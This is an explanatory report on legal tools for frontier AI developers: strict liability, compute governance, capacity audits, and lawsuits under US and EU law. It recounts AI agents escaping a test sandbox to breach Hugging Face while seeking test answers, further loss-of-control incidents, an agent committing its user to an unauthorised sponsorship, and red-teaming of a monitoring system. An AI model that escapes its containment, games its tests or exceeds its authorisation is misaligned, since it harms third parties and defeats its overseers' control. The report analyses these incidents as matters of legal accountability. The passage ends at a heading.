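# Strict liability, compute governance and capacity audits for frontier AI developers

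## What are the three instruments, and what problem are they meant to solve?

Frontier AI developers are companies that train general-purpose AI models at or near the limit of what the technology can do. Familiar examples of these models are the ones behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which can write, program, analyse data and operate a computer. Lawyers, economists and AI researchers have proposed three instruments for governing these companies, and legislatures have enacted parts of them. Strict liability makes a developer pay for the harm its model causes, however careful the developer was. Compute governance uses the chips and data centres needed for training to observe developers or stop them. In capacity audits, outsiders examine what a model can do and whether the company can keep it safe.

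All three instruments are meant to solve the same problem. A developer collects the gains from a release, but other people would bear much of any harm it caused.

### How a frontier model is made and released

Very few companies develop frontier AI. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, counted five to ten in the United States and put the cost of a system at hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, covers the largest American ones in *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026): OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI. It also counts the leading Chinese laboratories as frontier developers, since they compete on capability with fewer resources.

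A model starts as a neural network, in effect a formula with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In pre-training, the developer feeds the network huge quantities of text, images and other data, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), this stage takes weeks or months and occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The developer then refines the model in post-training, for instance with human ratings of its answers or with problems whose answers a computer can check. Because nobody writes the model's abilities in by hand, the developer cannot fully predict them and has to test the model to find out what it can do.

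The processing power this takes is called compute. Developers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication. The largest AI data centre that Epoch AI knew of in mid-2026, the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle, had the computing power of roughly 700,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, drew about 1.1 gigawatts and cost $35 billion. Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Most of this money goes on renting hardware. OpenAI and Anthropic own little of the hardware they use and rely on cloud companies such as Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon and Google, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*.

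A developer's staff often work with a new model before the public does. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Anthropic's Mythos model, which people at the company used widely in the later stages of its development. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview raised its staff's productivity fourfold on average. Companies use such models for jobs that include writing research code and generating training data for the next model. Bengio and colleagues note that the leading companies have internal systems more capable than anything the public can use. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), an early study, found that governance of internal deployment appeared to be absent, though California has since begun to require developers to assess the risks.

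Public release comes last and takes two forms. A developer can keep the weights on servers it controls and sell access through an app or a programming interface, which lets it watch for misuse and withdraw the model if it has to. Or it can publish the weights for anyone to download, but then it cannot recall them, and users can remove the safeguards.

### Who gains and who is exposed

An externality is a cost, such as the harm from factory smoke, that an activity imposes on people who have no part in it and that whoever carries out the activity does not pay. For frontier AI, the most often discussed example is a model that helps someone build a biological weapon. The developer earns revenue from the attacker's subscription, while the people who fall ill had no dealings with either. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests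 could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices build such weapons.

As a hypothetical example, suppose a company can release a model today or spend three months on stronger safeguards. The delay would cost the company $200 million and cost nobody else anything, and the safeguards would cut the chance of an attack that does $100 billion of damage from 1 in 200 to 1 in 1,000. That 0.4-percentage-point reduction saves $400 million in expected damage, so society is $200 million better off if the company waits. But if the company would pay none of the damage, waiting leaves it $200 million worse off. It will choose to wait only if it expects to pay for at least half of the damage. Nobody knows the true probabilities, which is a large part of the difficulty for every instrument discussed here.

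Ordinary market pressure does not close this gap. Paying customers harmed by a model can leave or demand better terms, so the developer bears some of the cost, but strangers harmed by it can do neither. Bengio and colleagues observe that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to a source. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists catastrophic risk alongside pollution and misinformation among the social costs that AI companies do not fully bear.

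Competition makes the problem worse, since a company that waits three months may lose its customers to one that doesn't. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, respondents said developers of general-purpose AI bear primary responsibility for dealing with its risks. They also put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 10 percent for five of 24 risks, even if companies and governments adopted cost-effective precautions. These are judgments, not measured frequencies, but the paper describes them as consistent with competitive pressure against precaution, which is what we would expect from the externality argument.

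Developers already bear some of the consequences when their models cause harm. A company whose model contributed to a massacre would lose customers and reputation, and injured people could sue it for negligence, meaning a failure to take reasonable care. The law professor Gabriel Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, thinks this exposure is too narrow. On his reading, a developer that ran all the standard tests before release would probably owe nothing if someone then got round its safeguards, even if its engineers knew the safeguards were unlikely to hold. The externality is therefore partial, and the dispute is over how large it is.

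### Before the harm or after it

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes the standard remedies for an externality as liability, which makes whoever causes a harm pay afterwards, and regulation, which constrains the act beforehand. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) distinguish a further option, in which a regulator fines a company for breaking a safety rule whether or not anyone was hurt.

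Both kinds of remedy aim to change what the company does before an accident, so the labels can mislead. Liability does this by making the company expect to pay damages if it causes harm. The remedies differ in when a public body must decide and what it must decide. An agency that writes a safety rule must decide in advance which precautions are enough, using whatever evidence it has. A court that awards damages decides after the accident, when it knows much more about what went wrong but people have already been harmed.

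Whether liability or regulation works better depends on the activity. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, named four considerations: whether the company or the public authority knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for all of the harm, whether it would face a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run. Frontier AI developers know far more about their models than any agency does, which favours liability. But the second and third considerations favour regulation, because an engineered pandemic could do more damage than any company could pay for, and the victim of an AI-assisted theft may never learn that a model played a part.

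People who agree about the problem can still favor different remedies. Weil holds that no regulator could at present write rules that ensure safety, short of a global ban on systems above some level of capability, and that developers are best placed to judge their own risks if they have to pay for them. Van der Merwe and colleagues see liability as a useful supplement to regulation, but would choose regulation if they could have only one.

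A model can also cause harm before its release. In one scenario van der Merwe and colleagues describe, researchers test a new, unreleased model by asking it to write a computer worm, which escapes and spreads to millions of machines. A rule that applied only at public release would not cover this accident, whereas a suit for damages could still succeed and a check during training might have prevented it.

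### What each instrument does

**Strict liability** applies to the developer after harm has occurred. Under strict liability, an injurer always pays for the harm it causes, while under negligence it pays only if its care fell below the standard a court sets (Shavell 2005, *Liability for Accidents*). US law reserves strict liability mainly for especially dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives or keeping wild animals. For example, a person whose tiger bites a neighbour pays even if the cage was a good one. Product liability is a separate branch of law and usually depends on a defect in the product.

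*Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a model bill from the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, shows how strict liability might apply to frontier AI. It would cover general-purpose models that took more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations to train and are powerful enough to cause catastrophic harm. A developer would be strictly liable if its model caused at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage or a significant disruption of critical infrastructure. Businesses that only use the model would be exempt, and smaller harms would stay under existing law.

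Strict liability makes a court's job easier. The court must establish the size of the harm and that the model caused it, but it need not decide how careful the developer ought to have been, which is a hard question in a field this young. Proving causation remains a real obstacle. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* makes the general point that nobody can internalise a harm, meaning bear its cost as their own, unless someone can trace it to them.

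**Compute governance** applies earliest, before or during training, and covers the companies that make chips, run data centres and rent out computing power as well as the developer. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes how governments could use control over the supply of computing power to see who is training large models, favour some uses or users over others, and enforce rules, for example by withholding compute from a company that breaks them.

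To govern compute, a government mostly needs physical facts: how many operations a training run will take, whose chips it will use, and which customer it is for. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* compares the amount of compute to the distance a car has travelled. A developer can estimate the amount before training and an outsider can verify it afterwards, so several laws use a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which duties begin. But a count of operations cannot show whether a model can design a pathogen, just as distance travelled cannot show where a car went. The paper therefore treats a threshold as a filter that picks out models for closer scrutiny. Control over the chip supply also becomes less effective once a model exists, since someone with a copy of the weights can run it on a small scale with far less hardware than its training took.

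**Capacity audits** supply the closer scrutiny. They ask what a system can do and whether its developer can contain it, and a developer can do well on one question and badly on the other. The first question covers, for example, whether the system could guide a novice through making a weapon or break into a company's network unaided. Containment depends on safeguards against misuse, protection of the weights from theft, and who inside the company has the authority to halt a release.

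Terminology in the literature is not settled. "Capability evaluation" usually means the first question only. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "frontier AI auditing" for an examination of the whole company, including its internal use of models, and reserves "verification" for checking whether a particular claim by the developer is true. The difference between evaluation and auditing matters because a company can truthfully say that outsiders have evaluated its model when nobody has examined its security or internal controls.

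Charnock and colleagues describe work of the second kind. David Rein of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), have tested non-public versions of the filters that Anthropic and OpenAI place around their models, and the companies used the results to strengthen those filters.

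An audit of this sort requires the developer to give auditors access, and it can take place before release, during internal use, or repeatedly as the system changes. It requires more information than the other instruments. Brundage and colleagues list model internals, training processes, governance records and interviews with staff, most of which no outsider can see without the company's cooperation. An auditor can only report findings, so someone else has to act on them. *The Case for Mandatory Pre-Deployment Safety Audits* would give that job to a regulator with the power to block a release.

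| Instrument | When it acts | Whom it binds | What it needs to know | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | After harm, though the prospect of paying works earlier | The developer | The size of the harm, and that the model caused it | Damages to the victims |
| Compute governance | Before and during training | The developer, chip makers, data centres and cloud companies | How much compute a run uses, where, and for whom | Loss of access to chips or cloud services |
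| Capacity audit | Before release, during internal use, and again as the system changes | The developer | What the model can do, and how the company secures and controls it | None of its own; a regulator could block the release |

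## What must someone harmed by a frontier model prove today?

A person in the United States who wants damages from a frontier developer will usually sue for negligence or product liability. State courts developed most of this law in disputes over older dangers. Van der Merwe and colleagues surveyed it in 2024 and found little if any case law on general-purpose models. Lawyers have had a real accident to debate since July 2026.

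### The Hugging Face breach

Hugging Face is an online platform for sharing AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of experimental models in an environment that should have had no open route to the internet. The models escaped and broke into Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face's investigation indicated that they were looking for the answers to the test. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state's complaint alleges the incident involved about 700 AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little human direction) over roughly two and a half days.

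Nobody at OpenAI told the models to attack anyone. The known victims are Hugging Face and the customers who owned five datasets the agents accessed. Hugging Face found no effect on other customer-facing models, datasets or applications.

### Negligence

To win a negligence claim, a plaintiff must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused damage of a kind the law compensates.

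Duty is the easiest element to prove in the Hugging Face case. Anyone whose activity foreseeably endangers other people or their property owes those people reasonable care, even if they are not customers. Duty is harder to prove when a malicious user directly causes the harm. A woman suing over the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI replies that it could not have known his plans and had no duty to warn.

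Most modern courts let a third party's misuse defeat a claim only if the defendant could not have foreseen it. That helps plaintiffs, since frontier developers warn that people may misuse their models. But van der Merwe and colleagues point out that some courts have shielded gun manufacturers even from claims over foreseeable misuse, partly because those courts thought such liability socially undesirable. Courts in different states could well disagree about AI too.

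To decide whether a developer breached its duty, courts look at safety statutes, expert opinion and industry practice, but frontier AI has few settled standards. The Hugging Face case is easier than most because a plaintiff can point to ordinary failures of isolation and monitoring without explaining why the network behaved as it did. California alleges that OpenAI ignored warning signs. According to its complaint, the company admitted to investigators that it lost control of agents during testing in more than 80 incidents, but had publicly disclosed only 27. The state's attorney general calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*).

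OpenAI's spokesman said the suit singles the company out over a challenge every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). This defense could help OpenAI, because Anthropic, Meta and Google have all disclosed similar intrusions by their own models, so OpenAI may have been no more careless than its competitors. But it could also hurt OpenAI, because a danger that every lab has identified is foreseeable, and US courts can find that a whole industry has been careless.

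To prove causation, someone harmed by a frontier model must first find out whose model it was. Mondaq's *When AI Becomes the Hacker* notes that Hugging Face had reported an intrusion to law enforcement before anyone knew OpenAI was the source, and that the models appear to have been loose for about a week before they were traced. *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes how OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki and the coding platform RubyGems in May. OpenAI did not disclose either incident until outside researchers uncovered it.

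A plaintiff who has found the right defendant must then show that the harm would not have happened without the breach. If a criminal used the model, the developer can argue that he would have caused the same harm with another model or with none. The plaintiff must also show that the harm was a foreseeable result of the carelessness, which is difficult when nobody can predict the steps an agent will take. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, discusses asking only whether the general class of failure was foreseeable. Yao thinks this test is enough to establish some duty of care but not to settle how to divide the blame when several parties contributed.

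The division matters because many harms involve a chain of companies and users. In one of Yao's cases, a man asked an agent to get him a speaking slot or some meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed on his behalf to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. He gave the instruction, but one company may have trained the model, another built the agent and a third supplied the tools it used. Yao would have courts read the agent's logs to find where it departed from what the user had authorised. This seems sensible, although a company that the plaintiff is suing will often hold the logs.

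Damage may be the weakest element of a claim over the Hugging Face breach. Negligence law mainly protects people's bodies and property, and US courts generally refuse to compensate strangers to the defendant for purely financial loss. They could therefore deny compensation for the cost of investigating a break-in or for the exposure of a dataset that nobody altered. When the harm is very large, judges sometimes limit a defendant's liability on the ground that an enormous bill would be unfair.

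### Product liability

Product liability focuses on the thing sold. The plaintiff must show that it is a product, that it was defective when it left the maker, and that the defect caused the injury. The defect can be in the manufacture of a particular item, the design, or the warnings. In many states, a plaintiff who claims a design defect must also show that a safer design was feasible at reasonable cost. That requirement makes design claims resemble negligence claims, although people often call product liability "strict".

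Courts have mostly held that software is not a product unless it is part of a physical object. The main ruling the other way came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, which a mother brought in a federal court in Florida after her 14-year-old son, who had used the company's chatbots, killed himself. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* recounts the company's argument that its app was software and not a tangible good. In May 2025 the court refused to dismiss the case. Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product* (2025) reads the ruling as treating the app as a product if the alleged defect is in its design, but not if it is in the ideas or expressions the app conveys.

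That ruling is weak precedent because it decided only that the case could go on, and the parties settled before the court reached the merits. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* treats the question of whether a chatbot is a product as still open after the order. Developers are still contesting it. According to the National Law Review, OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software based service" in the consolidated injury suits against it, and the publication expects the point to reach appeal courts before 2030. Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026) reports that Google argued, in a suit over another suicide, that a chatbot's changing outputs are not suitable targets for product liability.

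Even if a model is a product, its defect can be hard to locate. An engineer can examine a failed brake and design a better one, but a plaintiff who blames a model's weights would have to show that different training would have prevented the harmful output while keeping the model useful. Usually only the developer can run that experiment. It is much easier to challenge the features around the model. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, for example, the complaint faults ChatGPT for failing to disengage. A father's suit described by the Tech Justice Law Project pleads strict product liability, negligent design and failure to warn.

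The chatbot suits are easier in one respect than a suit over a catastrophe would be, because the person who died was usually the user and a transcript records what the model wrote. Someone whose hospital loses power in an AI-assisted cyberattack has no such record.

In the Hugging Face case, a safer design is easy to imagine. OpenAI said afterwards that it was building more isolated test environments, tightening internet access and adding monitoring. Federal courts do not let plaintiffs use later repairs to prove a defect, but they can admit evidence of those repairs to show that a precaution was feasible if the defendant disputes it. The larger obstacle is that product liability applies to companies that sell or distribute products, and OpenAI was testing these experimental models internally.

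### Who could sue, and the problem of intent

Hugging Face is the obvious plaintiff, but *Media Monitor* reports that it has chosen not to sue. Owners of the five datasets could also sue if they can show a loss. Either might prefer a hacking claim to a negligence claim, because hacking law covers the cost of responding to an intrusion.

Victims can sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking statute, which prosecutors also enforce. A violation generally requires the defendant to have knowingly or intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation. Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, explains that prosecutors must be ready to prove the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. Nobody has shown that OpenAI's staff knew their models were inside Hugging Face's servers when the attack began. Leonard Bailey, a former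 head of a Justice Department cybersecurity unit, told Johnson he would not look to this statute as it stands. The act also expressly rules out civil claims for negligent software design, which would be the most natural way to avoid having to prove knowledge or intent.

Elimu Kajunju, a privacy and cybersecurity attorney, disagrees. Kajunju argues that the first company this happened to could say it did not know its models would do such a thing, but that after several incidents no company can. This is a good argument that developers now know of the risk. But knowing of a risk may not amount to knowing of a particular intrusion, and criminal law usually treats the two differently.

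No court has decided how to establish intent when an AI program carries out an intrusion without human direction, according to Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*. The closest ruling came in August 2026, when a federal appeals court found that Amazon was unlikely to win a hacking claim against Perplexity, whose shopping agents had entered private customer accounts. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) interprets the ruling to mean that an agent cannot violate the hacking statute but the person behind it might. However, Perplexity's agents were acting for human users, unlike OpenAI's.

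Criminal charges look unlikely for now. FBI Director Kash Patel suggested to senators that the bureau would focus on people who create models to commit crimes, according to ABC News' *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (2026).

State law may be more promising. On 29 September 2026 the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI under California's computer crime statute. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes the complaint, which relies on a provision in force since January. The provision bars a company that developed or used an AI system from arguing in its defense that the system "autonomously caused the harm". OpenAI says the suit is "completely without merit".

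The provision removes an excuse, but the plaintiff must still prove its case. The California statute applies to someone who "knowingly" accesses a computer or causes access to it, so the court must decide what OpenAI knew. LASST alleges that the company knew hundreds of agents were running amok without proper safeguards, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*.

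### Suits by the states

State attorneys general can avoid several of these obstacles because they sue to enforce public law and need not have been injured themselves. In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* accuses the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, of marketing ChatGPT to the public, including children, while concealing serious risks. Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims* reports that Texas has also sued OpenAI and Altman under its consumer protection laws.

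California's suit of 16 November, the one about Hugging Face, has two grounds. The state says OpenAI misled the public about its safety work, in violation of California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. It also claims public nuisance, which covers interference with rights that a community shares. For the nuisance claim, the state does not have to identify each victim or put a price on a stolen dataset.

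The state wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices, give up profits from them and pay $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants. If the court counted each of the 80 alleged incidents as one violation per defendant, the penalties would total $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI, but the total would be far larger if it counted every customer the company misled. The court order and the loss of profits probably matter more than the penalties. None of this would fully compensate Hugging Face or its customers, although the state also seeks restitution of money or property that OpenAI improperly obtained. Fines under state laws written for frontier AI are separate from these penalties.

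### Is existing liability enough?

The Trump administration's case for leaving the rules alone rests on lawsuits like these. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, argue that existing liability law works better than new regulation. *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Bessent telling Congress that the best guarantee of safety is for creators to be liable for what they build. Bessent has also said he opposes a "liability exemption" for AI labs. One point in favour of this view is that negligence law applies to an attack on Hugging Face without a safety agency having to foresee it.

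The assumption that creators are liable is the weak point. Weil warns that agents could do things that would be crimes if a human did them, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, has more faith in judges. He told a Senate hearing on 30 September that the common law is flexible enough for new situations, and that state tort law and the Federal Trade Commission's powers over unfair practices could both help, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). But he warned that the need to prove intent could limit hacking law, and he urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers.

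Ohm told the senators that if they replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the reports on the breach, the result would read like an indictment with a confession in it. The substitution would also matter in civil law, because an employer is liable for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work, even if it supervised them carefully. Courts have no settled equivalent for software agents, so Bessent's principle, taken literally, is closer to the strict liability Ohm wants than to current law.

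Two bills in Congress would repair the existing system without making developers pay for every harm. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would create a federal product liability claim against AI developers. This would largely end the argument over whether a model is a product. According to Leake Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, the bill deals with opaque models by letting a court infer a design defect from the kind of accident that defects ordinarily cause, without proof of the specific defect. Most of the bill's tests depend on whether the design and warnings were reasonable, but one stricter part would hold developers liable for unreasonably dangerous products even if they had used "all possible care".

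The bill would also make a business that uses an AI system liable in place of a developer that is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*. The business could then seek repayment from the developer. Contract terms that unreasonably limit liability would be void. The act would apply to any suit begun after it became law, even if the harm occurred earlier.

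Hawley's second bill, with Senator Chris Murphy, is narrower and deals with hacking by AI agents. Accounts of its liability standard differ. Roll Call, writing before the text was out, reported that developers would be liable for reckless design and users for reckless deployment, and that criminal penalties for hacking would extend to both. Stanciuc describes liability for failing to put reasonable limits on a model's hacking skills. That standard would cover many more companies, because a developer can act unreasonably by failing to notice a serious risk, while recklessness requires knowing of the risk and ignoring it. Under either standard, a victim could sue without proving that anyone meant to hack.

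Neither the AI LEAD Act nor the Hawley-Murphy bill has become law. The AI LEAD Act went to the Senate Judiciary Committee soon after its introduction. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reported that the Hawley-Murphy bill was introduced on 1 October 2026. Bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would go further than either bill by imposing strict liability.

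### The European Union

The EU's new Product Liability Directive settles some questions that American courts are still arguing about. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. The injured person must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but need not prove carelessness. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove the defect or the causal link, the court can presume it once the claimant shows that it is likely. The manufacturer must then rebut the presumption.

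Only natural persons can claim under the directive, so a company like Hugging Face could not. The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), and damage to property or data, but not property used exclusively for professional purposes or any data used professionally. A manufacturer can also avoid liability if it never put the product on the market or into service, which would probably exclude an experimental model that broke out of an internal test. In most member states, it can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time. That defence might help developers of models with abilities nobody expected.

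A European company in Hugging Face's position would therefore have to rely on its own country's fault-based law. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make such claims easier. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault caused the system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

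## How would strict liability change what a developer does?

Under strict liability, victims would not have to prove carelessness. Strict liability would also change what a developer decides before anyone is hurt. The standard explanation comes from Steven Shavell, the legal economist whose comparison of liability and regulation appears above.

### Care and activity

Anyone who does something risky chooses how carefully to do it, which Shavell calls the level of care. They also choose how much of it to do, if any, which he calls the level of activity. Negligence and strict liability can produce the same level of care but different levels of activity.

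Suppose a developer preparing a release chooses among no special care, moderate care and high care. Courts treat moderate care as the legal standard. All figures are in millions of dollars.

| Care | Cost of care | Expected harm | Total cost to society | Developer's cost under negligence | Developer's cost under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Moderate | 10 | 30 | 40 | 10 | 40 |
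| High | 35 | 10 | 45 | 35 | 45 |

Moderate care is best for society because it has the lowest total cost. High care would reduce the expected harm by another 20 but cost another 25. Under negligence, the developer takes moderate care because that frees it from paying for any harm. Under strict liability, it pays for the harm however much care it takes, so it also chooses moderate care to minimize its total cost.

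Moderate care leaves 30 of expected harm, which the developer pays for under strict liability but not under negligence. If the release is worth 35 to the developer and nothing to anyone else, a developer under negligence compares 35 with the 10 that care costs and goes ahead. Under strict liability it compares 35 with 40 and doesn't, which is the right decision because the release would create 35 of value at a cost of 40. In general, if due care costs *x* and leaves expected harm *H*, the developer will go ahead with any release worth more than *x* under negligence, but only those worth more than *x* + *H* under strict liability.

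This result assumes that courts judge how a company released its model, not whether it should have released it. Negligence cases usually work this way. For example, a court considers whether a driver was speeding, not whether the trip was worth making. Because a model release is a single, documented decision, a court could in principle find the release itself negligent, and negligence law would then deter some of the same releases as strict liability. But the judge or jury would have to weigh all of the model's benefits against all the harm it might cause, which few courts would likely want to do.

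Courts also overlook some kinds of care. Suppose the developer could spend 8 on research into a new safeguard that would cut the remaining harm from 30 to 15. A court is unlikely to find a company negligent for failing to invent something, so under negligence the developer has no reason to spend the money. Under strict liability, the research lowers its total cost from 40 to 33, and the release worth 35 becomes profitable. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, counts this as a benefit unique to strict liability. He thinks it matters a great deal for frontier AI because nobody yet knows how to build systems that stay safe at arbitrarily high levels of capability.

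Strict liability does worse if victims often can't tell who harmed them. Suppose they can trace only a quarter of the harm to the developer. Taking no care then costs the developer 15 under either rule. Moderate care costs 17.5 under strict liability (10 for the care and a quarter of the remaining 30), so the developer takes none. Under negligence, moderate care still costs only 10, so the developer takes it. For harms as hard to trace as AI-assisted fraud, strict liability could therefore produce less care than negligence. This comparison favors negligence, though, because it assumes every victim who finds the right developer can prove carelessness. If only half of them could, taking no care would cost an expected 7.5 under negligence, and the developer would take none under that rule either.

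### From a flooded mine to a legal test

US courts can impose strict liability without legislation if they find that an activity is abnormally dangerous. The rule descends from *Rylands v Fletcher*, which the House of Lords decided in 1868. Rylands, an English mill owner, had a reservoir built on his land, and the water broke through disused mine shafts and flooded Fletcher's coal mine. Rylands had to pay, although he had not been careless himself. The judges held that a person who keeps something "likely to do mischief if it escapes" is liable for the damage its escape causes.

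In Factkeepers' *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI* (2026), Deven Desai, a professor of business law, argues that AI software probably fits this rule. His example is a company that loses control of a system it was supposed to keep in a sandbox, an environment isolated from other computers.

Modern American courts mostly work from the Restatements, summaries of case law by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars. Restatements do not bind courts but carry a lot of weight. Section 520 of the Second Restatement lists six factors for deciding whether an activity is abnormally dangerous:

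1. a high degree of risk of some harm to other people or their property
2. the likelihood that the resulting harm will be great
3. the inability to eliminate the risk by taking reasonable care
4. the extent to which the activity is not a matter of common usage
5. the inappropriateness of the activity to the place where it happens
6. the extent to which its dangers outweigh its value to the community.

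A judge weighs these factors together, and no single one is decisive. Section 20 of the Third Restatement replaces them with two requirements. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common usage. The definition no longer includes place or social value.

The factor about reasonable care closely matches the remaining harm in Shavell's model. In *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), a federal appeals court refused to hold the shipper of a toxic chemical strictly liable for a leak in a railway yard near Chicago. Judge Richard Posner reasoned that ordinary care could have prevented the leak, so negligence law was enough. He saw strict liability as useful where care cannot remove the risk and the sensible response is to move the activity, change it or do less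 of it.

### Does frontier AI pass the test?

The potential size of the harm is the easiest factor for a plaintiff to establish. Its probability is harder to prove, because no frontier model is known to have caused mass deaths and every estimate is a judgment. However, under the commentary to section 520, a fairly small probability is enough if the harm would be grave enough. Developers have supplied some of the evidence. Desai notes that Anthropic's October 2026 filing for a public share offering devoted numerous pages to the extraordinary risks its frontier models could pose.

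A plaintiff could cite Weil's point that nobody knows how to make the most capable systems safe as evidence that reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk. But the one large accident so far illustrates that point poorly, because better isolation would probably have stopped OpenAI's agents from reaching Hugging Face, much as better maintenance would have stopped the chemical leak Posner ruled on. A plaintiff may plead both negligence and strict liability, but evidence that simple precautions would have worked supports the negligence claim and weakens the strict liability claim.

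Whether an activity is in common usage depends on how the court defines the activity. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, but using them is ordinary. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that Wall Street firms, retailers and airlines are all deploying AI agents and tools. The commentary to section 20 treats running a town's electricity lines as common, even if a single company does it, because the wires reach most buildings. A developer selling a popular model can make the same argument. The argument is much weaker for an experimental model that nobody outside the company can use, and Desai thinks lawyers could argue strongly that a rogue system of this kind is not in common usage.

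Location matters less for software than for dynamite, since a model running in Iowa can do damage in Germany. The nearest equivalent to location is probably how well the developer has isolated a system from the internet.

Social value may be the hardest factor for plaintiffs. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, says in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) that courts that see AI as socially useful are unlikely to impose strict liability on its makers under current law. Calo expects that plaintiffs will have to prove negligence in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards, but thinks negligence liability can still push companies to improve, as it has in computer security.

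The claim is weaker still when a third party misuses the model. The Second Restatement extends strict liability to harm unexpectedly caused by someone else's innocent, negligent or reckless conduct, but does not list deliberate wrongdoing. Section 20 concerns the risk that remains when *everyone* takes reasonable care, which a terrorist does not. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that courts typically refuse to hold manufacturers strictly liable for dangerous objects that have left their control. A developer arguably keeps control of a model it runs on its own servers, but gives up control if it publishes the weights. Existing law might therefore treat publishing the weights more leniently, even though it cannot be undone.

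An unreleased model that escapes during testing and physically harms strangers is the best candidate for strict liability under existing law. The Hugging Face breach fits only part of that description, because the agents took data and section 20 covers injury to people and tangible property. Van der Merwe and colleagues think frontier development "could conceivably qualify" but stress how reluctant courts are to add to the list of abnormally dangerous activities. Desai is more optimistic. Judges seem likely to show that reluctance when they consider released models, so strict liability for those models will probably require a statute.

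### The ARCH Act

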